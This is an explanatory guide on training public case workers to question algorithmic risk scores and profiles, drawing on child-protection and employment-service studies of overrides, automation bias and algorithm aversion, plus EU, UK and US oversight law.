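# Training government case workers to question algorithmic predictions that conflict with their own evidence

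## How predictions reach a case worker, and what the law requires

A case worker is a public official who decides or recommends what happens to a person or family, such as whether to investigate a report about a child or how much help a jobseeker gets. Many case workers now see a prediction when they do this, which software produces from recorded data. It may be a number, a category or a few paragraphs of generated text. The case worker usually also has private evidence, which is information not available to the model, such as what a caller said and how, or what a colleague remembers about the family.

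Training case workers to question predictions mostly prepares them for cases where a prediction conflicts with their private evidence. In those cases, they can err by following a wrong prediction or by rejecting a right one. Either mistake can leave a child in danger or put a family through an unnecessary investigation.

### One risk score, from records to screen

A risk score is a number that a statistical model gives a case to express how likely a stated outcome is. The Douglas County Decision Aide is a convenient example because its builders documented how they made it in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019). Child protection staff in the county, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, Colorado, began using the tool in February 2019.

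The tool informs only one decision. When a teacher, police officer or relative reports a worry about a child, the county either investigates ("screens in") or takes no further action ("screens out"). Historically, the county screened out 30 to 40 percent of reports. Most reports go to a morning meeting, where at least two case workers and a supervisor discuss each one and try to agree.

The builders had some reason to think the sorting could improve. When they scored old reports, they found that staff had screened in 46 percent of the children with the lowest possible score, only 0.3 percent of whom were placed outside the home within two years. Staff had also screened out more than 40 percent of the children with the highest score, and 27 percent of those children were reported again and placed within two years. Screening decisions therefore matched later placements poorly. But this comparison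 evaluates staff decisions by the outcome the model predicts, so it can't show whether a particular low-scoring child needed a visit.

The researchers built the model from 221,519 rows of data on reports made between January 2015 and September 2016 in eleven counties in and around Denver. (They list Douglas among the eleven, but a later study of the tool describes the training data as excluding it.) Each row is one child on one report, so a report that names a victim and two siblings makes three rows. For every row, they computed 460 predictors from the state's child welfare and public benefits systems.

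| Kind of predictor | Number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | 218 | Programmes, how long the family took part, denials, sanctions |
| Child welfare history | 155 | Past allegations, reports and placements, juvenile justice cases |
| Demographics | 51 | Age and gender of the people on the report |
| The current report | 26 | How many victims, other children and alleged perpetrators it names |
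| Active cases | 10 | Open court and child welfare cases |

Nearly half of the predictors concern public benefits, so the model has far more information about families that have claimed them. The 26 predictors about the current report count the people involved and their roles. The model does not use the caller's allegations, so a bruise that a teacher saw this morning does not change the score. The researchers also tried 41 predictors related to race but left them out of the final model. According to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), the model also omits parents' criminal records, although staff could look those up themselves.

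The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{460} x_{460})}}$$

The $x$'s are the predictors and the $\beta$'s are the weights. Fitting the model means choosing weights so that $p$ is high for children in past cases whom the authorities removed from home and low for the others. The researchers used a variant, the lasso, that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. They fitted it on about 70 percent of the rows and tested it on the rest. XGBoost, a more complicated method that adds together many small decision trees, did better on the test data, but they kept the lasso because it was easier to deploy and interpret.

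A model's prediction target, the outcome it was built to predict, may differ from what the case worker must decide. In Douglas County, the model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within 24 months if the county screens the report in, while the case worker must decide whether to investigate now. Because agencies decide on removals, the model has learned from their past decisions as well as from what happened to children. Vaithianathan and colleagues call removal a proxy for a wider set of harms, and they checked it against some of them. Children who had ever scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as lower-scoring children to appear later in a fatal or near-fatal case. For Black children the ratio was only 1.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.9, which is too wide to establish that the ratio differs by race. The researchers still advised telling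 screening staff that the link between score and severe harm varies by race.

Staff see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the probability $p$. The software sorts children into 20 bands, giving a 1 to the 5 percent with the lowest risk and a 20 to the 5 percent with the highest. The cut-off points come from the whole Denver region, so a low-risk county like Douglas has many low scores. Each child on a report gets a score, and the report takes the highest one, so a report's 18 may belong to an older brother rather than the child the caller is worried about.

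In the screen Eiermann and colleagues show, a dial displays the score, and a chart next to it gives the predicted placement rate for every score from 1 to 20. When they collected their data, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of placement outside the home within 24 months, compared with 35 percent for children with a score of 20.

The system matches new reports to old records overnight, so the score arrives a day after the call, too late for emergencies. The county ran a four-week trial to decide when staff should see it. Seeing the score first might save time, but some staff worried that colleagues would automatically screen in every report with a high score. The county chose to show the score only after the team had made its own decision, which the team seldom changed afterwards. Investigators do not see the score at all, so that it doesn't influence their judgement.

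### What a score means for one child

Of every 100 children with a score of 20, the authorities will remove about 35 from home within two years if the model is right, and about 65 will stay. So 20 is a high score, but a case worker who reads it as "this child will be removed" will be wrong nearly twice as often as right. At the low end of the dial, "less than 5 percent" could still mean several dozen removals among 1,000 children. No score means a 50 percent chance of removal, not even a 10 in the middle of the dial, because the top score of 20 stands for 35 percent.

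The percentage describes a group of children with similar records. Two children with identical records get identical scores, even if a capable grandmother has just moved in with one of them and a parent's violent new partner has moved in with the other. Oregon's human services department (Oregon DHS), which has a similar child welfare tool, tells the public that it treats the estimate as information about how similar cases tended to go in the past, not as a definite fact about the future. That description seems about right, and it is a useful answer when a colleague asks what the number is for.

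The score does not show whether the allegation is true or whether it meets the legal threshold for opening a case. A predictor's weight does not show cause either. If benefit sanctions are correlated with later removals, the sanctions do not necessarily put children at risk. Before the launch, the county gave its screening staff three hours of training, which covered much of this. Trainers told staff that the score summarizes family history and contains no information about the current allegation, and that they could still screen in an allegation with a low score or screen out one with a high score.

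A score can also be wrong because the software attached the wrong records. The county's systems link people by first name, last name, Social Security number and date of birth, all of which have to match. If the caller doesn't know the stepfather's date of birth, the software may miss his history, and the score will probably be too low. A false match can add a stranger's history to a family's record. Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the matching on 8,117 people and found that it worked very well, and the county adopted some extra rules they suggested, so such errors may be uncommon. When they do occur, a case worker who knows the family can catch them.

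### Jobseeker profiles and generated text

Employment services use similar models to estimate how likely a newly registered person is to stay out of work for a long time, often a year or more. Typical predictors are age, schooling, work history and place of residence. Counsellors tend to see a group, such as "high risk" or "medium risk", rather than a number like the one Douglas County staff see. The group suggests how much support to offer, but policy determines which group gets the most. One service may give the most help to people with the worst odds, whereas Austria's employment service designed a model with three groups and planned to concentrate its support on the middle one. A counsellor has to know which policy applies to work out how a wrong prediction would harm the client. The counsellor's private evidence might be a firm job offer for the spring, or an illness that has got worse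 since the client filled in the form.

Text generated by a large language model is also a prediction, though it looks less like one, because the model composes it by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models can answer a benefits officer's question about the rules or turn the recording of a home visit into a draft case note. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) found that US public benefits programs use algorithmic systems more broadly, for tasks ranging from data entry to deciding who is eligible and how much care they get. A generated summary usually comes without a percentage, so the reader has no sign of how far to trust it. It may omit the most important remark or attribute the mother's words to the father, and an answer about the rules may cite a rule that does not exist. However, a case worker can check a summary against the recording the same day,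 which is not possible with a two-year risk score.

### Overrides, queries and two ways of going wrong

A query means stopping to check a prediction before acting on it. Suppose a child whose teacher has reported a burn gets a score of 3. The team could make a query by checking whether the software linked the stepfather's records. The team may then follow the prediction, override it or refer the case to someone else.

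An override is a final decision that departs from what the system recommends, as when the team investigates the burn despite the score of 3. The term fits the Douglas County tool a little awkwardly because the tool attaches no recommendation to any score. The county planned for two managers to share the review of every report that a team wanted to screen out despite a high score, which in effect treats a high score as a recommendation to investigate. An agency that wants to count overrides has to decide explicitly which scores to treat as recommendations, since it is hard to say what would count as overriding a 12.

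Automation bias means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The team would show it if they read the teacher's account of the burn but dropped the report because 3 is a low score. If no one had mentioned a burn and the child later came to harm, the team would have followed a wrong prediction, but not out of automation bias, because they had no evidence against it.

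Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's output even where it is more accurate than one's own judgement. For example, a counsellor might set aside a profiling model's prediction because a client is well dressed and talks confidently, even though the model has for years predicted who will find work more accurately than the counsellor has.

A single case is poor evidence of either failing. A team that screens out a child with a score of 20 has not necessarily shown aversion. Nor does the child still being at home two years later show that the team judged well, since that is true of about 65 in 100 such children. Training aims at appropriate reliance, which means following predictions when they are right and departing from them when they are wrong.

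### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, rewrote the Act's article on staff training and postponed its two main articles on oversight.

Article 4 covers training, which it calls AI literacy, and already applies. It covers providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them, such as welfare agencies. It originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what staff already know and the people on whom they will use the system. The new text adds that they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. An agency could probably comply by offering a fairly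 modest course, even if it did not improve anyone's decisions.

The oversight articles require more. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in such a way that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. It does not mention algorithm aversion, although a person who wrongly rejects sound output has arguably failed to interpret it correctly. A course that followed Article 14 to the letter would therefore probably warn staff about automation bias but not about algorithm aversion.

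The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out an agency's duties as the deployer of a system. The agency must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system in use and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses helps to make a decision about a person, the agency must tell that person.

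None of this binds an agency yet. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the listed fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Jobseeker profiling, asylum tools and benefits decisions look like candidates, but an agency's lawyers would need to judge whether a child protection score is covered. A provider can also treat a listed system as not high-risk if it documents an assessment that the system poses no significant risk, and some suppliers of summarising tools may try this. Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

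Data protection law applies in the meantime. DLA Piper, another law firm, believes that data protection law and the AI Act are converging in practice on what they require for human intervention. It advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring and training. An agency that starts now will have records on which to base a course.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Significant decisions of this kind require extra safeguards, including rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. The Act does not say what case workers should be taught. But a case worker who accepts every score without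 reading it is hardly meaningfully involved, so habitual deference could cause an agency's decisions to count as solely automated.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies using such systems are to train the staff who operate them, keep human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum does not directly bind a county like Douglas, where state law and local policy matter more. A trainer should check the British or American text for later amendments before quoting it to staff.

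None of these rules specifies what the training should contain, and some researchers doubt that oversight duties work at all. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban concede that it is not yet clear what training for human overseers should look like or which competencies they need, and they recommend that agencies monitor whatever approach they choose. They say more firmly that overseers need time to analyse the system's decisions and support when they overturn one.

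## Finding out whether staff defer too much or too little

Staff who follow wrong predictions need practice in noticing evidence against a score. The same practice could do harm in an office where staff already dismiss accurate scores, because it would give them more reasons to do so. An agency therefore has to find out which error its staff make before it designs a course. The override rate, which is the share of recommendations that staff override, can't show on its own which error is more common, though it is a sensible place to start and probably where most managers would.

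### Which records to pull first

An agency should split its override rate by direction, by score band and by worker. An average can hide a large difference between directions, as it did at Sweden's public employment service. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examined 130,705 decisions that 892 case workers there made about people who became unemployed in 2022. For each person, an algorithm recommended either searching for work independently or joining a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. Case workers overrode the recommendation 13.5 percent of the time on average, but they overrode about 9 percent of the recommendations to search independently and 54 percent of the recommendations to join a programme.

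Score bands matter because staff may treat an extreme score differently from a middling one. Splitting override rates by worker can reveal people who never override and others who do so constantly, but rates based on few cases are unreliable. A case worker whose underlying rate is 13.5 percent could easily override anywhere from 4 to 23 percent of 50 cases by chance. The mix of cases also affects the rate. Swedish jobseekers book a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so case workers there get roughly similar clients. But in an office that sends its hardest cases to its most experienced people, a high override rate may reflect the cases more than the person.

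The agency also needs to know whether staff looked at the prediction. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial of a child protection tool. An early draft reported that the tool slightly weakened the link between scores and decisions. Grimon and Mills later realised that the cases of 544 children in the trial had gone to an overflow meeting where staff never opened the tool. The effect disappeared once they removed those children from the analysis.

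A team that agrees with a high score may not be deferring to it, because the team might have investigated the family anyway. In Douglas County, the team decides once before it sees the score and again afterward, and the difference between the two decisions is the score's influence. An agency that shows the score at the start could ask staff to note which way they are leaning before they open it, perhaps for a month and in a sample of cases.

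Reasons for overrides are worth collecting, and the Swedish service requires them for one kind of override. But a log of overrides contains only cases in which staff disagreed with the system, so cases of automation bias, in which staff wrongly go along with a prediction, don't appear in it. To find those, someone has to read a sample of the cases in which staff followed the system and check the notes for evidence against the prediction.

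### Why the rate alone cannot settle it

Suppose that a share $q$ of the system's recommendations is wrong. Staff override a share $h$ of the wrong recommendations and a share $f$ of the right ones. The override rate $r$ is then

$$r = qh + (1-q)f$$

Appropriate reliance means that $h$ is close to 1 and $f$ is close to 0. The agency can count $r$, but it usually doesn't know the other three quantities.

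An override rate doesn't show how many errors staff made. Suppose an office received 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and its staff overrode 10 percent of the total. They made no errors if they overrode exactly the 100 wrong recommendations, but 200 errors if they overrode 100 right ones and followed all the wrong ones.

Extreme override rates are a little more informative. If staff override less often ($r$) than the system is wrong ($q$), they must be following some wrong recommendations, in at least $q - r$ of all cases. If they override more often than the system is wrong, they must be rejecting some right ones, in at least $r - q$ of all cases. So a rough estimate of the system's error rate can be enough to diagnose an office whose override rate is close to zero or very high. Even a rough estimate is hard to get, though, partly because the outcome is seen only for cases decided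 one way, a problem known as selective labels.

The override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and must win elections to keep their jobs. Just before an election, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they went back to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so an agency would have been wrong to take the fall in overrides as progress.

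### Child protection teams that seldom follow the score

The closest look at staff using a risk score comes from Douglas County, where Eiermann and colleagues obtained video recordings of screening meetings held soon after the tool's launch. They transcribed the 41 recordings that had saved properly, which covered 207 reports. Teams saw the score for a randomly chosen subset of these reports. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In one, a team was about to screen out an allegation of physical abuse when it saw a score of 16. A member then pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's lacerations. In the other, a score of 20 made a case worker uneasy about screening out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another report open. The team contacted the colleagues handling that report and proposed a single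 investigation.

Otherwise, teams mostly kept to what they had decided. Across the reports, the score had no detectable relationship with the decision to investigate (p = 0.72, so a relationship at least this strong would turn up by chance about 72 times in 100 if there were none). When the score matched their view, staff noted this and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. Staff found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted them, they looked for faults in the tool instead of reopening the case.

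Staff were right that the score could not reflect a recent divorce or an injury described in the current report. But several assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, though the model does not use them, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. Training can fix the error of explaining away a score by citing a predictor the model doesn't have.

The transcripts don't show what later happened to the children, so they aren't enough to diagnose algorithm aversion. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. They note that in a larger trial in the same county, staff were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases when they could see the score.

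Grimon and Mills's trial is a good reason for caution. It took place in another large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named on 2,832 reports. Teams of about five people heard each report read aloud, looked up the household's score if they had access to it, and talked until they agreed. A computer randomly assigned whether the team could see a household's score, and the household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

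Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this estimate is somewhat uncertain (p = 0.068). A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change with slightly firmer statistical support (p = 0.046). The researchers worked within a programme that the tool's developers lead, but the hospital records came from outside the child protection agency.

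The improvement came from teams choosing different children to investigate, not from obeying the score. Teams investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the tool, and in both groups children with high scores were about as likely to be investigated as children with low ones. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the group with the tool, compared with 6 percent in the other group. The children whom teams screened out also later suffered less harm when the team had seen a score.

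The difference was largest among children with a score of 20 whom the team screened out. These children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams didn't have the tool, and about 0.1 above when they did. So teams that saw a 20 and overrode it mostly did so for the right children, although the numbers are small and the difference is again only borderline significant (p = 0.070).

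In the meeting notes, teams with a score more often mentioned siblings and custody. When discussing children with higher scores, they also more often used words that separate new events from old ones. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted more than 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving staff the work of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the current allegation.

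Decisions therefore varied with the score about as little in this county as in Douglas County, yet the tool seems to have protected children. If the agency had measured only compliance, it might have concluded that its staff were ignoring the tool and trained them to follow it more closely. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this policy would have done no better than the teams that had the tool.

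*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found weaker results in a third county, a large one in the western United States that in December 2021 launched a model much like Douglas County's. For technical reasons, teams that met in the morning could display the score and teams that met in the afternoon could not. The main analysis of screening decisions covers 6,845 records. In the fullest version of that analysis, the tool lowered the share of low- and medium-risk reports that teams screened in by roughly nine percentage points, with a wide margin of error, and made no clear difference to high-risk reports.

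These effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even though staff recorded using the tool more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the tool or learned to disregard it, and that the model may also have become less accurate. Their design is weaker than a randomised trial, partly because unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating morning and afternoon meetings before the launch. Still, the findings suggest that an agency that judges adoption by how often staff open the tool could overestimate its influence.

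### Overrides that make decisions worse

In Sweden, case workers' overrides made matters worse on average, by the measures Rambjer could construct. Rambjer compared case workers with the algorithm by looking at jobseekers left to search on their own. Suppose a case worker leaves 87 percent of clients to search on their own. If those clients find jobs more often than the 87 percent the algorithm would have chosen, the case worker has done better at saving programmes for people who need them.

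After correcting for outcomes that nobody could observe, Rambjer found that the case workers' choices led to an employment rate 1.3 percentage points below the algorithm's. Only 20 percent of case workers beat the algorithm, though about 71 percent did better than assigning people at random. According to the employment service, the algorithm classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification. The service replaced this version in 2023 because it performed poorly.

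But this comparison assumes that case workers were trying to do what the algorithm does, which is to predict who will find work without help. The employment service wants to help the people most at risk of long unemployment, but it also wants to raise total employment, which means helping the people who gain most from a programme. Suppose a programme would raise one jobseeker's chance of finding work from 20 to 22 percent, and another's from 50 to 65 percent. The algorithm would send the first person to the programme, but the second would gain far more. If a case worker notices this and overrides the algorithm, the comparison will count the decision as a bad prediction.

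The reasons case workers recorded show that they had other aims. They had to give a reason whenever they departed from a recommendation for job search assistance, a coaching programme provided by private companies. Rambjer sorted these reasons into categories and compared the share of people in each who found full-time work within six months with the average for the whole population, about 56 percent.

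| Reason for choosing independent search instead | People | Employment compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or starts a job soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Case worker thinks the person will find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already gets help from an employer- and union-funded organisation | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company board, so is ineligible | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
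| Declines the programme | 195 | 32 points lower |

When case workers overrode the algorithm's prediction because they expected someone to find work, they were right more often than would be expected by chance. Rambjer argues that if poor forecasting explained the whole shortfall, this group should have done worse than a random selection. The comparison is rough, because these jobseekers had already been unemployed for at least six months and so differed from the wider population. Still, it suggests that case workers are unlikely to be simply unable to predict who will find work.

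People who declined a programme did very badly. Their case workers gave way to their wishes, although the rules allow a case worker to insist and to refer someone who still refuses for a possible sanction. Whether case workers should give way is a policy question that a lesson on probability would not help answer. The board members found work less often than average, so an analyst who checked only employment would count the overrides in their cases as mistakes, even though the case workers were applying an eligibility rule.

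Other aims explain many of the overrides, but Rambjer estimates that overriding at the average rate, rather than never, lowered full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points. After a year the estimated effect on employment was smaller and could have been zero, though cumulative earnings were still about 3 percent lower. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects warranted, and case workers corrected this by giving more places to people born in Sweden. The Swedish-born jobseekers' employment then fell, while the immigrants' did not change. Case workers who beat the algorithm overrode it less often than the others but were no more experienced or better paid, so an agency can't identify them by seniority.

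*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, is an older study with starker results. It covers bail decisions, in which a judge can override an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. It found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2023 working-paper version adds that the other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data come from one American city, according to the NBER summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, so the percentages may not carry over to other courts, let alone to welfare offices. Differences between individuals probably do carry over, since Sweden's case workers also varied a good deal. A course that tells everyone to override less would be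 wrong for the minority whose overrides help.

### Staff who defer too much

Staff in job centres across Poland probably deferred to an algorithm. Between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, they interviewed unemployed people at a computer, which gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and used the total to put the person in one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. The second profile took in 65 percent of unemployed people and the third took in 33 percent, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. The ministry had intended the profile as advice, and staff could reject it, but early statistics suggested that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland*.

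A rate that low would be reasonable only if the profiles were almost always right, which is hard to believe. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (2021), a statistical analysis of the tool in a Polish sociology journal, concluded that its data and model both failed basic standards. If the tool put even 10 people in every 100 in the wrong profile, clerks must have let at least 9 of those 10 errors through. Nobody seems to have checked the profiles case by case, so the true error rate is unknown.

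The clerks' reasons matter more to a trainer than the exact number. AlgorithmWatch reports that most lacked the time to think about individual decisions, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. A clerk in this position may already know that a profile is wrong, so training in how to spot errors would achieve little until the agency gave its clerks more time and stopped punishing them for reasonable overrides.

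Fear of blame may influence judges as well. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who got algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright argues that judges face less blame if a released defendant commits a crime when they can point to the recommendation. If so, the recommendation would influence even a judge who learned nothing from it.

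An agency whose screens sort scores into coloured categories can test for something similar with its own data. Two reports with almost identical predicted risks may fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so one appears in orange and the other in red. If staff treat them very differently, they are reacting to the colour. Haim and Vaithianathan made this comparison and found that staff screened in more reports, and ordered more formal investigations, just above the boundary between high and very high risk. Most of the other boundaries had no such effect, and at the lowest boundary, screening rates unexpectedly fell as the category rose. The colours therefore had a modest and inconsistent influence. An analyst can easily repeat the test wherever the agency stores the underlying probabilities.

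### What Allegheny County's staff did with wrong scores

A more direct test of deference is to see what staff do when the displayed score is known to be wrong. Such a test arose by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which began using a child protection risk score in August 2016. A fault in the county's database wrongly turned some of the model's inputs to zero, so staff saw scores that differed from the ones the model would have produced with correct data.

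De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk. This held even when an override required a supervisor's approval, as when screening out a child with a predicted placement score of 18 or more. Staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had two ways to notice a score that looked wrong.

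Most of the errors were small, so the episode does not show how staff would cope with a system that was often badly wrong. It also does not show that they caught every error. But any agency that keeps both the displayed scores and the underlying records can run the same check by recalculating a few months of scores, picking out those that would have changed category, and reading the files to see what staff did.

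Allegheny County also shows how easily a comparison between staff and algorithm can mislead. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran an earlier analysis after the county sent them corrected data. They compared staff decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child the tool rated as high risk. That rule would have screened in 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool screened in 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points.

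The researchers conclude that staff reduced the tool's racial disparity. That is true compared with the hypothetical rule. But before the tool arrived, staff had screened in 50.5 percent of Black children and 42.7 percent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points, so the figures are also consistent with staff working much as they had before. An agency that approves of how its staff depart from a tool should check what they did before the tool existed.

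The accuracy result was even less stable. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0 percent of the time and staff 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, staff were ahead, 50.4 to 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate, and they point out that staff were not trying to predict the same thing as the tool. If cleaning the data differently can reverse the result, an agency shouldn't redesign its training because of a two-point difference.

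### Why the results differ

Private evidence is part of the explanation. Child protection teams hear an allegation that the model never receives, so they sometimes have good reason to depart from its score. Grimon and Mills think that leaving the allegation out of the model may even have helped, because it reminded staff that much of the work was theirs. However, judges also see and hear things in the courtroom, and most of them overrode the algorithm no better than at random. Private evidence improves a decision only if it bears on the outcome and the person gives it about the right weight.

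Discussion may help case workers give a score the right weight. A case worker in a team who thinks a score of 19 doesn't fit the family has to tell colleagues why, and someone may disagree. The Swedish case workers made their decisions individually, as judges typically do in bail hearings. In Grimon and Mills's trial, larger teams seemed to benefit more from the tool, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on, and the agency had not assigned team sizes at random. Discussion can't be the whole explanation, because Douglas County's teams also talked through every report, and the score rarely changed their minds.

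Timing might explain some of the contrast between those two counties. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams saw the score after hearing the report and before they deliberated. Douglas County's teams saw it only after they had made up their minds, so they were mainly inclined to explain away a score that contradicted their decision. Deciding first guards against automation bias, but it may also have made the tool less useful to staff. None of these studies compared the two orders directly, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

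Staff in the trial also seem to have understood their tool better than staff in Douglas County, some of whom did not know which records their score used or what it meant. Trial staff knew what went into the score, and before the trial they had worked through examples in which it should not decide the matter. In one example, a child had no recorded history, but the report clearly alleged sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised history and did not measure every kind of future risk.

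Finally, overrides are easier to judge when the prediction target closely matches the decision. In the bail study, the researchers judged accuracy by a fairly definite outcome, so an override that did no better than chance is hard to defend on that measure. A Swedish case worker, however, has to balance need, likely benefit, eligibility rules and the client's own wishes. Many overrides in that setting reflect a disagreement about what the decision is for, which the agency has to settle before a trainer can teach anyone to decide well.

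An agency can start with the closest match in the table, then read a sample of case files to check whether the explanation is correct.

| Pattern in the records | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides, although the files contain evidence against the prediction | Deference, perhaps from lack of time or fear of blame | Give staff time and backing, then practise noticing and recording contrary evidence |
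| Staff follow scores that recalculation shows to be wrong | Nobody checks the data behind the score | Practise checking records and the matching of names |
| Decisions change sharply where the colour changes | Staff react to the label | Teach the probabilities on either side of the boundary |
| Staff question a score only when it contradicts them | They use the score to confirm their first view | Practise on wrong scores that agree with the first view |
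| Staff often override because they expect a different outcome, and are usually wrong | Algorithm aversion, or too much weight on weak evidence | Give feedback on past overrides and teach which evidence predicts the outcome |
| Most overrides cite eligibility rules or the client's wishes | Aims other than prediction | Clarify policy first, then practise applying it |
| Decisions bear no relation to scores | Either neglect or good use of other evidence | Compare outcomes before choosing any training |

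## Listing what the system misses in language and social context

Some of Douglas County's case workers explained away risk scores by pointing to parents' criminal records, which the model doesn't use. A one-page list of what the model uses, what it predicts and what only the case worker knows might have prevented that. An agency needs a separate list for each of its systems, because two tools that produce a score from 1 to 20 may use different records.

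### A list for one referral

Suppose the child with a score of 3 whose teacher reported a burn is a six-year-old boy in Douglas County. The list for his referral might look like the table below. Entries in the same row are unrelated.

| What the model uses | What it predicts | What only the case worker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims, other children and alleged perpetrators on the report | The authorities will remove a child from home | The teacher saw a round burn on the boy's arm this morning |
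| Age and gender of the people on the report | within 24 months | The boy told the teacher that his stepfather did it |
| Past allegations, reports, placements and juvenile justice cases | if the county investigates this report | The stepfather moved in last month |
| Benefit claims, denials and sanctions | (for the highest-scoring child on the report) | An aunt next door looks after the boy most evenings |
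| Open court and child welfare cases | | The stepfather has a conviction for assault, which staff looked up |

The agency should fill in the first column from the developers' documentation, because people who use a tool every day can still be wrong about what goes into it. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Call screeners take calls to the child protection hotline and recommend whether to investigate, and supervisors make the final decision.

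Most of these staff knew very little about the inputs to the county's score, though many had used it for years. Several believed that a report with more people on it gets a higher score. Additional parents, victims and alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but additional children lower it. One call screener said that the allegations made no difference, then reran an old case with two new allegations and saw the score go up. Unlike Douglas County's model, Allegheny's does use the current allegation, though only as a broad category such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse".

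The county had told its staff little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented anyway by running the score with and without a particular relative, and one was wary of entering too many allegations in case the score rose unfairly. An agency with the same worry could list the inputs without their weights. Staff would then know which facts the model lacks but would find it harder to work out how to raise or lower the score.

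The middle column should form a complete sentence, since "high risk" means little without an outcome and a time frame. Below it, the agency should write the question the case worker has to answer, which here is roughly whether the law calls for an investigation of this report now.

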